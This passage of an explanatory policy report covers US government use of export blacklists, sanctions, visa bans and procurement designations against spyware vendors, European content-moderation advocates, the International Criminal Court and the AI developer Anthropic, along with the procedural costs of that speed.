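NSO was still on the list in May 2026, when Representative Summer Lee demanded a briefing on its links with the administration. Her office's *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (2026) cites a court filing in which NSO said it was foreseeable that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency would use Pegasus. NSO does not appear to have been removed since.

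### Washington as a customer

The main obstacle to an American agency buying Pegasus is Executive Order 14093, which Biden signed in March 2023. The Entity List does not prevent such a purchase. The order bars agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Agencies may still use other spyware. Trump has reportedly decided to keep the order.

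In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the American branch of Paragon, an Israeli company whose Graphite spyware can read encrypted messages. The Biden administration paused the contract on 8 October to check whether it complied with the 2023 order. ICE lifted the pause on 30 August 2025, as the journalist Jack Poulson first reported from procurement records. The "Biden Order" in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *ICE to Gain Access to Spyware After Biden Order Dropped* (2025) is that pause, not the 2023 order, which remained in force.

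While acting director of ICE, Todd Lyons later told members of Congress that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for investigating fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organizations. He cited the drug's "unprecedented lethality" and traffickers' use of encrypted messages, and certified that the tool complied with the 2023 order, according to NPR (2026). He did not name the tool's maker. In May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon. A procurement notice shows the contract closed on 20 January, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign-made spyware*. It is therefore unclear whose spyware ICE has been using.

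Critics doubt that ICE vetted the tool properly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Congress to Limit ICE’s Access to Spyware Technologies*, Nadine Farid Johnson said that customers had already used spyware like Graphite against journalists and dissidents, and asked Congress to set limits. In January 2025, WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users. Lee complained that the department would not hand over its legal analysis or say whom ICE had targeted.

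Lyons's reasons are serious, and the police need ways to investigate people who use encrypted phones. But a certificate that nobody outside the government can check is weak protection against the abuses that led the US to blacklist other vendors.

### Visa bans over content moderation

The government has also used these powers in disputes unrelated to hacking. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans under the same provision it uses for its spyware policy. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

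Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organized efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. Officials singled out Breton for his role in the EU's Digital Services Act and for a 2024 letter warning Elon Musk about the act before Musk interviewed Trump. On this view, foreigners who press for censorship of Americans have no right to enter the country.

European leaders called the bans intimidation. They argued that the EU had passed the act democratically and that it governs what platforms do in Europe. The American statute forbids excluding most foreigners for statements that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary of State personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest requires it.

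Ahmed was the only one of the five with an obvious route to court, because he was a permanent resident living in the United States. He sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Within weeks, his organization published its estimate of how many sexualized images Grok had made. Governments and victims rely on groups like his for evidence about abusive AI tools, and researchers who might lose their visas have reason to be more cautious.

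### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

On 9 October 2026 the Treasury put the International Criminal Court itself on the SDN List, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), a notice that also covers an unrelated penalty. The Treasury acted under an order Trump signed in February 2025, which the government had already used against individual judges and prosecutors.

The administration argues that the court has no authority over the United States or Israel because neither joined it. The court nevertheless authorized an investigation that could include American personnel in Afghanistan and issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court says it may try anyone for crimes committed on its members' territory, and it counts both Afghanistan and Palestine as members. Its supporters add that sanctioning judges for their rulings threatens the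 independence of any court.

OFAC issued four general licences with the listing that allow certain transactions, including some involving telecommunications and business software, pension payments and the court's detainees. Without them, American suppliers would have had to stop providing the court with software or anything else.

The earlier sanctions on court officials also led two American human rights advocates to stop helping the court's prosecutor because they feared penalties. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from enforcing the sanctions order against them, finding that it probably violated their freedom of speech.

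### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Entity List and the Treasury's cyber sanctions cover only foreigners, so the Pentagon used procurement law against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Congress wrote the laws behind the label mainly to guard against sabotage and spying through equipment and software.

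The government argued that a supplier that could influence its model was a security risk. The concern is real because a commander cannot rely on a tool that its maker might restrict during an operation. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one and accepted the government's security argument, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

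Courts thus give an American developer a much better hearing than a foreign one. Anthropic could invoke the First Amendment, and it had rulings from two courts within the year. But winning in one court did not remove the other designation, and judges still gave great weight to the government's view of security.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect other AI companies. If a provider's control over its hosted model counts as a security risk, a developer that restricts harmful uses may be a less acceptable supplier than one that gives up control by publishing its weights. Unlike the spyware listings, the designation arose from limits the company wanted to place on its product.

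### Speed and its costs

These powers are most useful where nobody is in a position to sue. Lawsuits can also be slow, and WhatsApp waited six years for its injunction. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Wyden's office asked BIS to list several hack-for-hire companies that Reuters and Citizen Lab had identified, including the successor to the Indian firm Appin. The office said it wanted to cut off their access to American software, cloud infrastructure and security tools.

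The same speed makes mistakes more likely, and weak review makes them harder to find. The Pentagon keeps a separate blacklist of companies with alleged links to China's military, which is open to ordinary court review. In 2021 a judge examined the evidence against the phone maker Xiaomi and found it flimsy. The evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder that some 500 other entrepreneurs had also received. The Pentagon soon dropped the listing. The Entity List may contain similar errors, but no judge examines the evidence for its listings in this way.

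Private organizations often go further than the law requires, which can hurt lawful research. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, the engineering association IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, removed about a dozen Russian developers from their official roles, citing compliance requirements. Open-weight AI models also depend on strangers improving one another's work, which a listing could discourage even though export controls do not cover published models.

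The government could improve its procedures without delaying the initial listing. It could publish its reasons for each removal and set a deadline for answering petitions. Judges could also adopt the British practice of letting security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, see secret evidence and challenge it for a party who is not allowed to see it. These steps would all come after a listing took effect, so the target would lose its suppliers or bank accounts just as quickly.
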